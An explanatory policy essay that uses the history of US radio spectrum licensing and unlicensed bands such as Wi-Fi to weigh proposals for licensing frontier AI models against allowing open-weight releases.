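# Licensing Frontier AI or Allowing Open Weights: What the Spectrum Debate Shows

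## What is licensed in radio, and what would be licensed in AI?

Radio spectrum is the range of electromagnetic frequencies that carry wireless signals, from AM broadcasts to satellite links. For about a century, governments have required a license for most uses of it. In 1985 the United States began to let a wider class of devices transmit without a license in certain bands, which Wi-Fi and Bluetooth later came to use.

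Governments face a choice about artificial intelligence that sounds similar. One proposal is to license frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A developer would need government permission before training, using or releasing one. The rival position is to let developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. The two can overlap, since a licensing agency could permit a release. What does the radio record show about innovation, interference and enforcement, with and without licenses, and which of those findings still hold for frontier models and their weights?

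### Frequencies and interference

A radio wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes per second, measured in hertz. A million hertz is a megahertz (MHz), and a billion hertz is a gigahertz (GHz). A band is a range of frequencies.

When someone streams a film to a laptop over Wi-Fi, the router is a transmitter. It sends out waves at about 2.4 GHz and encodes the film as small changes in them. The laptop contains a receiver, which responds most strongly to the router's frequency and filters out most others. A microwave oven heats food with waves in the same band and leaks a little of them, so turning one on nearby can make the film stall.

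When a microwave oven disrupts a film streaming over Wi-Fi, the router's signal still crosses the room. *The Invisible Infrastructure* (Westling, 2026) explains that electromagnetic waves can pass through one another, and that interference occurs in the receiver, when it can no longer distinguish the router's signal from the oven's. A better receiver would reduce the interference, so the transmitter is not always what needs fixing. The oven also doesn't use up the channel, which is as good as before once the oven stops.

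The damage usually comes by degrees. Claude Shannon's formula of 1948 gives the most data that a channel can carry:

$$C = B \log_2(1 + S/N)$$

Here $C$ is the capacity in bits per second, $B$ is the width of the channel in hertz, and $S/N$ is the ratio of signal power to noise power. With a channel 20 MHz wide and a signal a thousand times stronger than the noise, the capacity is about 200 million bits per second. If the oven's leakage acts like ordinary noise and raises the total noise tenfold, the capacity falls to about 133 million, which is still plenty for a film. The film would stop only if the oven were much noisier or the laptop were at the far end of the house.

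Every radio system receives some interference, so regulators need a threshold for acting on it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages all US spectrum except the federal government's own, uses the term "harmful interference" for signals that endanger a navigation or safety service, or that seriously degrade, obstruct or repeatedly interrupt a service operating within the rules. A new user that only adds some noise does not meet this threshold.

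Westling distinguishes two kinds of spectrum scarcity. Technical scarcity comes from limits on how many systems can work at the same frequency, place and time, and legal scarcity comes from the number of licenses a regulator chooses to issue. The two can diverge, and much of the later dispute between advocates of licenses and advocates of open bands was about how far they had diverged.

### Three ways to govern a band

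The FCC's *Report of the Spectrum Rights and Responsibilities Working Group* (2002) sorts the options into three models. The oldest, command and control, still covered most US spectrum at the time. Under this model, the regulator decides what a band is for, writes technical and service rules, picks the licensees and polices them. The rules could be very narrow. In one band, cable companies with relay licenses could send video but not voice or data, and broadcasters could not use digital transmission for their auxiliary links, even though the stations at the other end had to convert to digital television. Public-safety agencies and radio astronomers defended the model, telling the working group that a market would undervalue their work.

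Under the exclusive-use model, a licensee gets a block of frequencies in a defined area, chooses its own technology and service, and may sell or lease the right. Technical limits protect neighboring users from interference. The group's best example was Personal Communications Services (PCS), the mobile-phone bands between 1850 and 1990 MHz, where licensees could offer almost any service except broadcasting. Such a right resembles property, though the U.S. Code's *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* provides for the use of channels for limited periods, "but not the ownership thereof". Since 1993 the FCC has sold many of these licenses at auction. Its auction authority lapsed in March 2023, and in July 2025 Congress restored it through September 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *History of the Federal Communications Commission's Spectrum Auction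 Authority* (2026).

The remaining model is unlicensed use, and the router in the kitchen is an example. It runs under Part 15 of the FCC's rules, whose terms are set out in *General conditions of operation* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. The user may transmit without a license, but must cause no harmful interference and must accept any interference from licensed stations, other unlicensed devices or equipment such as the oven. If an FCC representative gives notice that the device is causing harmful interference, the operator must stop and may not resume until the fault is fixed. Neither years of trouble-free operation nor prior approval of the device gives the operator a right to the frequency.

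The FCC group used "commons" and "open access" interchangeably for this model, but the distinction is useful. A commons is a resource that many users share under enforced rules, while open access lets anyone use a resource without rules on how. The 2.4 GHz band is a commons because Part 15 devices must obey power limits and other technical conditions, and need approval before they can be sold.

Few bands follow one model cleanly. For example, the group found a hierarchy of users between 902 and 928 MHz, with federal radiolocation systems at the top and both licensed amateurs and unlicensed devices at the bottom.

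### Hosted and open-weight models

Training an AI model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, so who has them matters in practice.

With a hosted model, only the developer has the weights. ChatGPT users, for example, send requests to servers that OpenAI controls and get answers back. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and Meta's LLaMA models were a prominent early case. Many people call such models "open source", but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. The framework, written jointly by Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes models itself, describes which controls a developer gives up by releasing the weights.

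| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run it? | The developer, on behalf of users it admits | Anyone with enough computing hardware |
| Who can alter it? | The developer, and customers as far as it lets them | Anyone able to fine-tune it (train it further on new data), including to strip out safeguards |
| Who can see how people use it? | The developer, within its own service | Nobody has an overall view |
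| Who can correct a flaw? | The developer, for all users at once | The developer can publish a fix, which each user may ignore |
| Who can withdraw it? | The developer | Nobody, once copies have spread |

The last row matters most for licensing. A developer can open a hosted model at any time, but cannot close an open-weight one. In exchange, outsiders can do things that a hosted service rarely allows, such as examining the model's internal workings, checking the developer's claims, or running the model on their own premises with data that must not leave the building. "Anyone" needs a qualification, because the largest models take substantial hardware and skill to run and fine-tune, as Tse and colleagues note. Far more people can download these models than can do much with them.

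### Two meanings of "license"

The spectrum and AI debates both use the word "license," which can mean two different things. An exclusive license gives its holder a share of a closed market. If a city caps the number of taxi permits, for example, a qualified driver may be unable to get one. A fitness license, such as a driver's license, is available to everyone who passes a test, no matter how many others already have one.

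American administrative law does not separate these kinds of license. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) points out that under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies operate, a license can be a certificate, an approval, a registration or any "other form of permission". The two kinds of license differ in what happens when there are two qualified applicants.

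In radio, two qualified applicants often cannot both get a license. Under the U.S. Code, the FCC must hold an auction when it accepts "mutually exclusive" applications for a new license, with some exceptions such as public-safety radio. For personal communications services, that meant applications for the same frequency block in the same area, according to the rule as reproduced by FindLaw. Applicants must also pass a fitness test, in which the FCC may ask about their character, finances and technical qualifications, but passing does not guarantee a license. In *Policy Lessons from Personal Communications Services*, Carter, then a lawyer at the FCC, adds that another reason to keep the number of licensees small is that the agency can deal with a manageable set of sophisticated users whom it can identify and who have strong reasons to obey.

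The radio licenses at the center of the spectrum debate, the ones carriers pay billions for, are exclusive, but not every radio license is. In amateur radio, the FCC licenses individual operators in three classes and assigns no frequency to anybody, as the website PolicyRisk notes.

Most proposals for AI licensing call for fitness licenses. The best-known came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2023 asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and enforces safety standards. His proposal does not cap the number of licensees. Two companies can train or run similar models without interfering with each other's output, so the technical reason for exclusive radio licenses does not apply to AI. AI licensing is closer to regimes in which a company needs approval before it sells a product. The Cato Institute's *Exorcists versus Gatekeepers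 in Risk Regulation* calls this "screening" and cites the Food and Drug Administration as the example.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, compares AI licensing with radio more closely. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he calls a license "an act of exclusion" and reports that the spectrum licensing he oversaw, more than three million licenses in all, was anti-competitive and enriched incumbents. But much of what he describes follows from granting exclusive rights to a limited resource, and he notes that AI algorithms are not scarce in the way the airwaves are. His experience is therefore weaker evidence against a fitness license than he suggests.

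A fitness license can shut people out through its cost. Biber and Ruhl argue that paperwork, legal fees and the work of learning the process are largely fixed costs, which weigh most on small applicants, while firms that already have a permit find renewal easier. The burden also depends on the permit's design. Biber and Ruhl distinguish a specific permit, where the activity is forbidden until an agency approves the individual case, from a general permit, where a whole class of activity is allowed unless the agency withdraws permission. Altman's version sounds like a specific permit. A rule that let any developer proceed after filing a notice would be closer to a general permit and would burden small companies less.

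Radio's fitness regime is equipment authorization, the testing and approval a device needs before sale. Wheeler's favorite example is Tickle Me Elmo, a toy that gave off a weak radio signal and so had to meet FCC criteria. The FCC's *Authorization of Radiofrequency Equipment* (2017) requires a company to show that a device complies before importing or marketing it. Marketing includes advertising and shipment for sale, although the eCFR's *Marketing of Radio-frequency Devices* allows narrow exceptions, such as trade-show displays with a warning notice.

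Equipment can be approved in two ways. For some equipment, the supplier can have the device tested, keep the records and declare that the device conforms. Other equipment needs certification. According to the FCC's *Approval Guide*, a laboratory that the FCC recognizes must test it, and a private certification body then examines the file. Under the eCFR's *Equipment Authorization Procedures*, that body grants the application if the equipment can meet the technical standards and approval would serve the public interest. Any number of router makers can get approval, but equipment on the Covered List, a national-security blacklist, cannot be authorized.

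The AI equivalent would be pre-release review, in which a government or third party tests a model before release and can block it. The parallel is fairly close for a hosted model, but weaker for open weights because of how the rules treat modified devices. An FCC certification covers later units that are identical to the tested sample, and anyone who modifies the device without the holder's authority becomes responsible for its compliance. People download open weights largely to modify them. A fine-tuned copy is no longer the model that the laboratory tested, and whoever made it may be impossible to find. Altman's agency could also "take that license away", which would matter a great deal to a company running a hosted model but would not affect weights already on other people's machines. Any fitness test for an open-weight model therefore has to catch most problems before release, and it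 has to cover what others could turn the model into.

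## What did the advocates of licenses and of open access to spectrum argue?

The Radio Act of 1912, which Congress wrote mainly with ships in mind, required American radio stations to get a license from the Department of Commerce, but no official yet had the power to refuse one. Broadcasting then grew quickly, and by December 1922 there were 576 licensed stations. The larger ones kept raising their power to reach whole cities, so their signals began to interfere with one another.

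Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, tried to use licensing to keep stations from interfering with each other, and the courts stopped him twice. Leibovitz recounts in *The Great Spectrum Debate* that the Intercity Radio Company put a powerful telegraph transmitter in lower Manhattan, to the dismay of the Navy and the New York Times. Hoover tried to revoke its license, but a court ruled in 1923 that the 1912 Act gave him no power to refuse one. He went on assigning frequencies and hours of operation until 1926, when a court held in the Zenith case that he had no power to do so. For several months spectrum was in practice open access, with no enforceable rules about who transmitted where, and stations chose their own frequencies and fought over the best ones.

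Congress responded with the Radio Act of February 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the commission could set frequencies, power limits and hours, and could issue licenses for up to three years if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity." The FCC inherited this system in 1934. The Supreme Court gave the standard justification in 1943, when Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that there was "a fixed natural limitation" on how many stations could operate without interfering with one another. He reasoned that the government had to regulate the spectrum because it could not accommodate everybody.

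### Had the courts already found an answer?

A Chicago lawsuit complicates this history. In September 1926 the station WGES moved from 1200 kilohertz to 950, close to the 990 used by the Tribune Company's station WGN, which had built an audience of more than 500,000. The Tribune Company sued Oak Leaves, one of the operators of WGES. The defendants answered that every other frequency would also cause conflicts, and that a separation of 40 kilohertz was enough if stations and listeners tuned their equipment properly. Judge Francis Wilson sided with WGN, drawing on trademark law and on the water law of the American West, which gives the first user of a stream a right to keep using it. He held that "priority of time creates a superiority of right."

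The economist Thomas Hazlett used this case to argue for a different history, which Moss and Fein (2003) summarize in *Radio Regulation Revisited*. In his account, the courts had begun to create property rights that would have ended the interference, and politicians stepped in because they did not want that solution. Hoover declined to appeal the ruling against him and let the disorder build until Congress acted. Established broadcasters accepted public-interest duties in return for protection from newcomers, and Congress gained influence over a new medium. Leibovitz's account partly agrees, since he describes leading broadcasters who welcomed regulation as a way to deter competitors.

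Moss and Fein agree that lawmakers knew they could make spectrum private property, but give a different explanation for why they rejected the option. They find a persistent fear in the legislative debates that a few owners would control a powerful political instrument. In their view, lawmakers turned to regulation because spectrum was scarce and radio was politically influential, and neither factor alone would have ruled out private ownership.

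The debates show only what legislators said, so they can't rule out the motives Hazlett describes. But Hazlett's alternative is less proven than he suggests. One trial judge had settled a dispute between two known stations in the same city. Disputes among hundreds of stations, whose signals cross state lines at night, would have been much harder for the courts.

### Prices instead of administrators

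In 1951 Leo Herzel, a law student at the University of Chicago, proposed that the FCC lease channels to the highest bidder. He argued that society benefits most when a channel goes to the producer who can pay most for it. *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?* (Medema 2024) traces how the economist Ronald Coase took up the idea, at first with reservations. In a 1956 lecture Coase worried that the use of one frequency affects what others can do with neighboring ones. He said this might mean that a single organization, presumably the FCC, should be the landlord of all frequencies.

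Coase had changed his mind by 1959, when he published *The Federal Communications Commission*. He pointed out that almost every resource is scarce, and that Americans usually allocate it by price. People who tried to grow wheat and park cars on the same field would also get in each other's way, and property rights in land prevent that. The scarcity Frankfurter cited therefore explains why somebody has to choose among applicants, but not why an official should.

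Coase also thought officials would choose badly, because an agency has no monetary measure of costs and benefits and cannot know everything that business managers know about their own needs. *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), a Fraser Institute book chapter on spectrum, opens with a passage in which he asked why the FCC should decide whether a frequency went to the police, a taxi service or a film company keeping in touch with its stars. Under his scheme, users would buy rights to frequencies and could resell, divide or combine them as circumstances changed.

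### How two stations would bargain

Property rights would also have to deal with interference between neighbors. Coase's example was a doctor whose neighbor, a confectioner, ran noisy machinery, but the same reasoning applies to radio. Suppose that station A would gain $100 a day by raising its power, and that the added interference would cost station B, on a nearby frequency, $60 a day. The net gain would be $40 a day.

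| Legal starting point | What the stations do | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A may raise its power | B would pay at most $60 to prevent it and A would want at least $100, so A goes ahead | +$100 | −$60 |
| B may forbid the increase | A pays B a price between $60 and $100, say $80, and goes ahead | +$20 | +$20 |

The power goes up in both cases, and the law affects only who pays whom. If B stood to lose $150 instead, the power would stay down in both cases. A regulator could reach the same results, but it would need to know both figures, and each station would have a reason to exaggerate its own.

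The result depends on bargaining being cheap. Economists call the expense of making a deal its transaction costs. Coase's 1960 list of these costs, in course readings from Occidental College, includes finding out whom to deal with, informing them of the terms and negotiating. If a deal between A and B cost $50 a day to make, it would not happen, because the stations would have only $40 to share. The outcome would then depend on who started with the legal right, since A would raise its power if the law let it and keep it low if the law gave B a veto.

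Coase seems to have recognized this late. No draft of the 1959 article survives, but Medema infers from letters that Coase added most of his caveats after friends objected. The economist Duncan Black told him that some ways of reaching a final settlement would waste more money on legal costs than others. The law professor David Cavers pointed out that someone with the right to cause a nuisance could threaten to cause it just to collect a payment. For example, a radio station could plan a power increase it didn't need and charge a neighboring station for canceling it.

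Now suppose that A's extra power harms a thousand people with radio receivers instead of one station. Their total loss is still $60 a day, or 6 cents each. If each of them has a right to clear reception, A needs a thousand agreements. Even if each agreement cost only 5 cents to make, the total would be $50, more than the $40 gain. Any one of them could also hold out for a large share of that gain, since A needs everybody's consent.

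Giving A the right instead doesn't solve the problem. If the thousand people stood to lose 15 cents each, they would lose $150 in total, so they would be better off paying A $100 not to raise its power. But each would do better by letting the others contribute, so they might never collect the money. A would then raise its power even though the increase did more harm than good.

Coase accepted that the case for property rights was weaker, and the case for general regulation stronger, when many people were involved. His example was smoke from many chimneys that harms many people. But he thought most radio disputes involved few parties, and Yoo (2012) notes in *Beyond Coase* that Coase was confident contracts and general legal principles could handle the complications.

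This was reasonable for broadcasting, because a station can bargain on behalf of its audience. If interference drives listeners away, the station loses advertising, so it has a reason to object. A mobile carrier with an exclusive license does much the same for its customers. Exclusive rights can combine many small claims into one, but they offer little to people who are harmed and have no such representative.

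### The case for a commons

In the 1990s, some critics accepted much of Coase's attack on the FCC but denied that anybody needed exclusive rights to a frequency. In *Supercommons*, Werbach (2003) credits the technology writer George Gilder and the network engineer Paul Baran with voicing the idea first, and the scholars Eli Noam and Yochai Benkler with developing it.

Noam's position was the closest to Coase's. He wanted to let anyone enter a band, but he expected open entry to make the band scarce. At that point, "a price mechanism is required" (Noam, quoted in Brito, 2006, *The Spectrum Commons in Theory and Practice*). Users would pay for access to a crowded band, and nobody would own it.

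Benkler (1997) made a more radical argument in *Overcoming Agoraphobia*, that there is "no such 'thing' as 'spectrum'", only people using equipment to communicate. He saw the government's task as coordinating that equipment, which it had been doing by forbidding most people to transmit. It treats cars differently, letting anyone buy one and follow the rules of the road. Benkler thought that a competitive market in radios could bring the benefits that Coase's followers expected from a market in frequencies. If a band grew crowded, for example, buyers would have a reason to pay for radios that worked better in those conditions.

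The case for open access depended on a change in technology. Both licensing and private ownership assumed that one party would transmit at high power over a narrow channel while everyone else stayed off it. Early receivers needed that arrangement because they could not separate strong signals that were too close together. By the 1990s, receivers had enough computing power to pick weak signals out of a mixture, which made several kinds of sharing practical.

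One of them is spread spectrum, in which a transmitter sends a weak signal over a wide range of frequencies. According to Shannon's formula, a signal must be about a thousand times stronger than the noise to carry 10 million bits per second over a channel 1 MHz wide. If the transmitter spreads the same data over 100 MHz, the signal needs to be only about 7 percent as strong as the noise. This spread signal would reduce the capacity of a conventional station using 1 MHz of the same band, with a signal a thousand times stronger than its noise, by only about 1 percent.

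Devices can also take turns by dividing time into slots, or by listening before they transmit and waiting if the channel is busy. Benkler later added that radios could relay one another's messages, or use their antennas to help a neighbor decipher a signal. If so, a new device could add some capacity. The Technology Liberation Front's *Is a Spectrum Commons Chimerical* (2007) objected that Benkler's brief discussion of the economics did not come close to showing that such techniques had made exclusive rights obsolete.

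The commons writers could also use transaction costs to argue against Coase. A laptop may need a channel for only a few thousandths of a second, and negotiating with the owner would cost far more than the transmission was worth. A sharing protocol built into the device manages access automatically, without negotiation. But smarter radios need more processing and use more power. Benkler (2012), in *Open Wireless vs. Licensed Spectrum*, argued that computation and electric power were the truly scarce resources in wireless communication.

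In 1997 Benkler called the efficiency comparison between open and licensed bands "at least indeterminate" and gave two other reasons to leave room for open bands. His political reason was that an infrastructure nobody owned would give individuals more say over what they could communicate. He also expected exclusive licensing to be impossible to reverse once companies had paid for their rights and built networks around them, so he asked the FCC to limit its auctions and to warn buyers not to count on renewal. But opening a band is hard to reverse too, since somebody would have to clear millions of unlicensed devices out of it.

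Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, put more weight on innovation. In *The Future of Ideas*, he wrote that innovation "moves too slowly when it must constantly ask for permission" from agencies under political control. He still wanted the government to certify that devices were fit to share the spectrum.

Werbach's "supercommons," the most far-reaching of the open-access proposals, would let anyone transmit anywhere, at any time and in any way, without keeping to a designated band. People who suffered serious interference could sue, much as they can sue a careless driver, and transmitters who followed accepted standards would have some legal protection. But lawsuits, like Coase's bargains, work poorly when many weak signals add up to a problem, because victims may not be able to tell who sent them, and each may lose too little to go to court.

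### Crowding and idle bands

In *Spectrum Abundance* (2003), Benjamin describes the objection to open access that a popular commons would attract more traffic than it could handle, and the reply from several leading commentators that technology had solved this problem.

The spread-spectrum example shows what each side got right. Suppose that a hundred transmitters share the 100 MHz band, that their signals all arrive equally strong, and that each receiver treats the other signals as noise. Each user gets about 1.3 million bits per second, instead of the 10 million a user would get alone. Together they send about 127 million, so sharing greatly increases what the band carries. But the hundredth user gained 1.3 million bits per second by joining, while the other ninety-nine lost a total of about 1.1 million, which the newcomer had no reason to take into account. Better receivers or relaying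 would improve these figures, but the capacity would still be finite.

This mechanism causes the tragedy of the commons, the ecologist Garrett Hardin's 1968 name for the overuse of a resource that everyone can use and nobody can close off. His example was a pasture open to every herdsman. Brito points out that real English commons admitted a limited group and restricted their grazing, and that Hardin later said he should have written about the "unmanaged commons." The tragedy is therefore an argument against open access, and it applies to a commons only if its rules are poor or unenforced.

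The opposite problem is the tragedy of the anticommons, in which so many people can block the use of a resource that it goes to waste. The legal scholar Michael Heller gave the example of Moscow after the fall of Communism, where busy sidewalk kiosks stood in front of empty stores. Several parties held rights over each store, and it was hard to get them all to agree on a tenant.

Hazlett (2004), in *Spectrum Tragedies*, saw the same pattern in American radio. FCC measurements in five areas in 2002 found some bands in heavy use and many others idle much of the time. Under the traditional rules, a television station had no right to use its channel for mobile phones, even if this would interfere with nobody, so it could not sell that right to a phone company either. Hazlett blamed such FCC restrictions for the idle bands, and the commons writers largely agreed with this criticism. He proposed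 giving licensees exclusive rights with broad freedom over how to use them.

Hazlett argued that unlicensed bands could be either overused or underused. If the FCC sets the power limit too high, devices crowd one another out. If it sets the limit too low, it rules out useful long-range networks. An owner who made such a mistake would lose revenue and have a reason to correct it, but the FCC gets no price signal from a free band. Hazlett conceded that simple limits work fairly well for local or occasional uses, where few users compete for the same space. His objection was strongest for networks that cover wide areas.

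The economist Gerald Faulhaber and the computer scientist David Farber tried to combine the two positions in a 2002 working paper. They proposed private ownership of frequencies with an easement, a right for anyone to transmit on an owner's frequency as long as this did not meaningfully interfere with the owner. Werbach reports that commons advocates rejected such compromises as the property regime in disguise.

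It would be difficult to decide which devices the easement should cover. In the earlier example, one spread-spectrum device reduces a conventional station's capacity by about 1 percent and might well qualify. A hundred of them would reduce it by about 30 percent, although none would do more harm than the first. Somebody would have to set a limit on the total and decide which devices to exclude once they reached it.

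### Who writes the rules?

Brito disputed that a commons could escape government control. Sharing works only if somebody sets and enforces rules, and most commons advocates gave that job to the government. They often compared their model to highways and Central Park, but Brito noted that drivers must obey the state's traffic rules and that anyone who wants a baseball field in the park needs a city permit. A regulator that sets a power limit also favors some technologies and excludes others. Brito therefore expected the delays and lobbying that Coase had found in licensing to reappear in the rules for devices. Benkler himself had warned in 2002 that command and control could return "through the equipment rules."

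Brito was right that a commons needs a rule-maker, but he understated the difference between writing general rules and choosing users one at a time. A regulator that sets a power limit does not have to decide whether a particular applicant deserves to transmit, so it has less opportunity to favor one company over another. Companies can still lobby over the limit.

Part of this disagreement was about words. Brito counted rule-making as control, while Benkler used the term only for decisions about who may transmit, so they could describe the same band differently while agreeing on how it worked. Whether spectrum is a "thing" matters even less, since airlines compete for airport landing slots, which are not physical objects either. Bustamante, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Unassigned Spectrum*, treat both licensed and unlicensed bands as systems of property rights, though the rights differ.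 They add that many licensees already have to tolerate some outside users, such as ultra-wideband devices, which spread very weak signals over a wide range of frequencies.

Other disagreements were about facts. The two sides disagreed about whether sharing technology would improve faster than demand grew, whether trading frequencies would cost more than building protocols into devices, and how far a regulator's limits would be from the best setting and how long it would take to correct them. Theorists could not answer these questions from first principles, and the answers could differ from band to band. In 2002, the FCC's Spectrum Policy Task Force thought that technology could do much to prevent scarcity in a commons, but said that if scarcity arose anyway, the rules might have to change and prices might be needed. Later market evidence settled some of these questions better than others.

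Coase's bargains work when rights are clear and tradable, the people affected are few or have a representative, and money can make up for the harm. A commons works when devices reliably follow the sharing rules and most signals are too weak to interfere with distant users. Both also depend on interference ending when the transmitter stops. Because it does, a bad rule can waste years of a band's use but doesn't damage the band itself.

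## Which brought more innovation, licensed or unlicensed spectrum?

In May 1985 the FCC let anyone operate spread-spectrum radios without a license in three bands, near 915 MHz, 2.45 GHz and 5.8 GHz. Wi-Fi and Bluetooth both started under these rules, though the FCC had no such products in mind. Marcus (2009), who promoted the decision as an FCC official, recalls in *Wi‐Fi and Bluetooth* that it grew out of a program to remove outdated technical rules. The aim was to let companies try new technology as long as they kept interference within limits.

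The bands, known as the ISM bands, were poor because microwave ovens and other industrial, scientific and medical machines already gave off radio waves there. The FCC chose them partly because existing users everywhere else objected to newcomers, according to Marcus Spectrum Solutions' *Early Civil Spread Spectrum History*. Makers of cordless phones still opposed the plan because they feared that the FCC would adopt it and ignore their own request for more spectrum. Most of the telecommunications industry also opposed it. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Triumph of Wi-Fi* (2023) names Lucasfilm, which had trouble transmitting the voice of the Star Wars robot C-3PO, as one of the few supporters.

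The first products were for warehouses and shops. In 1986 a Canadian company, Telesystems, began developing a spread-spectrum system for barcode scanners, and in 1988 it received the first FCC authorization for such a radio at 900 MHz, according to the equipment maker Cisco. Engineers from several companies then worked on a common standard so that different makers' radios would work together. They finished the first version, called 802.11, in 1997. It carried 2 million bits per second, and a 1999 version carried 11 million. Wi-Fi is the trade name for equipment that follows these standards. Bluetooth, which covers shorter distances, came out in 1998.

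Lehr (2004), in *The Economic Case for Dedicated Unlicensed Spectrum Below 3GHz*, points out that around 1999 most analysts expected phone companies to deliver wireless broadband over their licensed "3G" networks. In 2003, customers bought 22.7 million Wi-Fi units, worth $1.7 billion, that used unlicensed spectrum instead.

The legal scholar John Blevins, whose argument the Regulatory Review discusses, credits the FCC with nurturing unlicensed use for decades and rejects the common view that Wi-Fi was a happy accident. The FCC did add 300 MHz of unlicensed spectrum near 5 GHz in 1997. This is still consistent with Marcus's account, because the FCC deliberately opened spectrum to products it could not yet identify, then added more once it saw some of them working.

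### Benkler's seven markets

By 2012 there was enough experience with licensed and unlicensed spectrum to compare them, and Benkler tried to do so in seven markets. He was answering Thomas Hazlett and Evan Leo, who had compared sales. In 2006, companies worldwide sold about $225 billion of equipment for wide-area networks on licensed spectrum and only $3.8 billion for local networks on unlicensed spectrum.

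Benkler thought this comparison was badly misleading when a new technology does a job much more cheaply. In the same year, American newspapers earned $4.75 billion from classified advertisements, about 190 times the revenue of the website Craigslist, but that ratio didn't measure how well each one helped people sell used furniture. He therefore looked at which technology buyers had adopted, mostly using reports from market-research firms. The Ford Foundation and the Harvard Law School Library helped pay for the data.

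| Market | What Benkler counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile broadband | Data traffic of phones and tablets, December 2011 | About 40% over Wi-Fi |
| Smart electricity meters | Communication units shipped in the US, early 2012 | 75% unlicensed, 1% cellular, most of the rest wired or on other licensed bands |
| Healthcare | Share of the wireless market, 2010 | About 80% open, 17% cellular |
| Inventory tracking | Technologies in use | Mostly unlicensed radio tags, but cellular for express parcels |
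| Access control | Main manufacturers' products | Mostly unlicensed |
| Mobile payments | Early US systems | Unlicensed, such as E-ZPass toll tags |
| Fleet management | Technologies in use | Mostly cellular or satellite |

Benkler's explanation is that most uses need a connection only in some places or at some times. Wi-Fi is enough to monitor a hospital patient, who stays in one building. UPS, which then had the largest commercial fleet in the country, recorded data on each truck and uploaded it over the 900 MHz band when the truck returned to the garage. Monitoring a heart patient out for a walk or tracking an express parcel in transit requires coverage everywhere, so both relied on cellular networks. In one experiment he cites, researchers drove through a town where open Wi-Fi covered only 11 percent of the area. They could still take 45 percent of the load off the 3G network, because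 many applications still work if their data arrives a little late.

His best evidence that the rules themselves mattered comes from electricity meters. The United States had a continuous 26 MHz unlicensed band around 915 MHz. Europe had only 3 MHz below 1 GHz for general unlicensed use, split into two pieces, with much lower power limits. American utilities mostly bought unlicensed mesh networks, in which meters relay one another's messages. In Europe only about 15 percent of the market was wireless, all of it cellular, and the rest sent data along the power lines. Landis+Gyr, a large manufacturer, sold mesh systems in North America and cellular ones in Europe.

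Benkler concedes that the electricity grids differ too. A European transformer serves more homes, which makes sending data over power lines cheaper. This could explain why Europe used less wireless of any kind, but it explains less well why the same manufacturer chose different radios on the two continents. Some of the difference probably came from spectrum policy.

### How much can adoption show?

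Adoption is a reasonable sign that a technology is useful, but a weaker measure of innovation, since a widely used product need not be new. Benkler's measures also differ between markets, and for several he gives examples instead of shares. His "open wireless" category is broader than unlicensed spectrum. In healthcare, it includes a band that is reserved for medical monitors and that hospitals must register to use.

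The result can depend heavily on whether one counts units or revenue. For remote patient monitoring, one forecast that Benkler cites put cellular at 2.5 percent of North American units shipped in 2016 but 44 percent of revenue.

Traffic volume has a similar problem as a measure. Streaming a film at home uses far more data than calling for help from the roadside, but the call may be worth more. Benkler accepts that this could in principle justify the higher price of cellular data. He doubts that it explains the whole price, because a few large carriers dominated the market and customers found it hard to switch.

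An opposite bias favors licensed spectrum, because FCC power limits kept unlicensed devices to short ranges. Cellular's lead in fleet management is partly a result of those limits. The study shows that, despite critics' doubts, unlicensed spectrum had become important in many markets under the existing rules, but not what would have happened if the FCC had licensed the 2.4 GHz band or opened a cellular band to unlicensed use.

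### What exclusive licenses brought

A Wi-Fi router reaches a few hundred feet at most. To serve phones along a highway, a company has to build and connect towers across the country, and it will hesitate if others can later crowd its frequencies. Hazlett estimated around 2004 that US mobile networks had attracted more than $100 billion of capital and served more than 160 million subscribers. He put the consumer surplus, the benefit to customers beyond what they paid, at over $80 billion a year. In 2009, he and Roberto Muñoz made an estimate of at least $150 billion, according to congressional testimony by Skorup (2014) of the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group.

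Hazlett (2023), in *Rent-Seeking for Spectrum Sharing*, stresses that these licenses let mobile carriers move from one generation of equipment to the next without asking the FCC to approve each new service. By his account, such flexible licenses covered only about 15 percent of the prime spectrum below 6 GHz but carried the most valuable wireless services. FCC auctions had raised more than $200 billion since 1994. The total reflects how much carriers expected to earn, but the money went to the government and did not pay for towers.

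Hazlett and Benkler both use the iPhone as evidence. After Apple launched it on AT&T's network in 2007, iPhone users consumed so much data that the network became congested. Hazlett says AT&T responded as the owner of a crowded resource should, by adding base stations, moving to faster technology, buying more licenses and charging heavy users more.

Benkler points out that while AT&T waited for more spectrum, it bought Wi-Fi hotspots, nearly 30,000 by the end of 2011, and iPhones switched to home and office Wi-Fi wherever they could. AT&T's $1.9 billion purchase of licenses from Qualcomm did not close until December 2011. Both accounts are right about part of the response. Licensed and unlicensed spectrum relied on each other, since the iPhone needed a national cellular network to be a useful phone and the network needed Wi-Fi to carry some of the iPhone's traffic.

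The episode gives less support to Coase's idea that trading would move spectrum to its best use. According to Benkler, Clearwire controlled about 150 MHz in most major markets, nearly as much as AT&T and Verizon together, and by one estimate used about a tenth of its capacity. Cable companies left other licenses unused for years. AT&T could not simply rent Clearwire's frequencies, because AT&T's phones and towers worked on different ones. Regulators also scrutinized large deals. Many licenses were sold, but trading was too slow to meet a sudden rise in demand.

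Exclusive control made it easier to retire old equipment. After T-Mobile acquired the smaller carrier MetroPCS in 2013, it moved 3.5 million customers to new phones and reused the frequencies within months. Skorup contrasts this with the 2.4 GHz band, where decades-old baby monitors may still be transmitting and nobody can recall them.

### Unlicensed bands that disappointed

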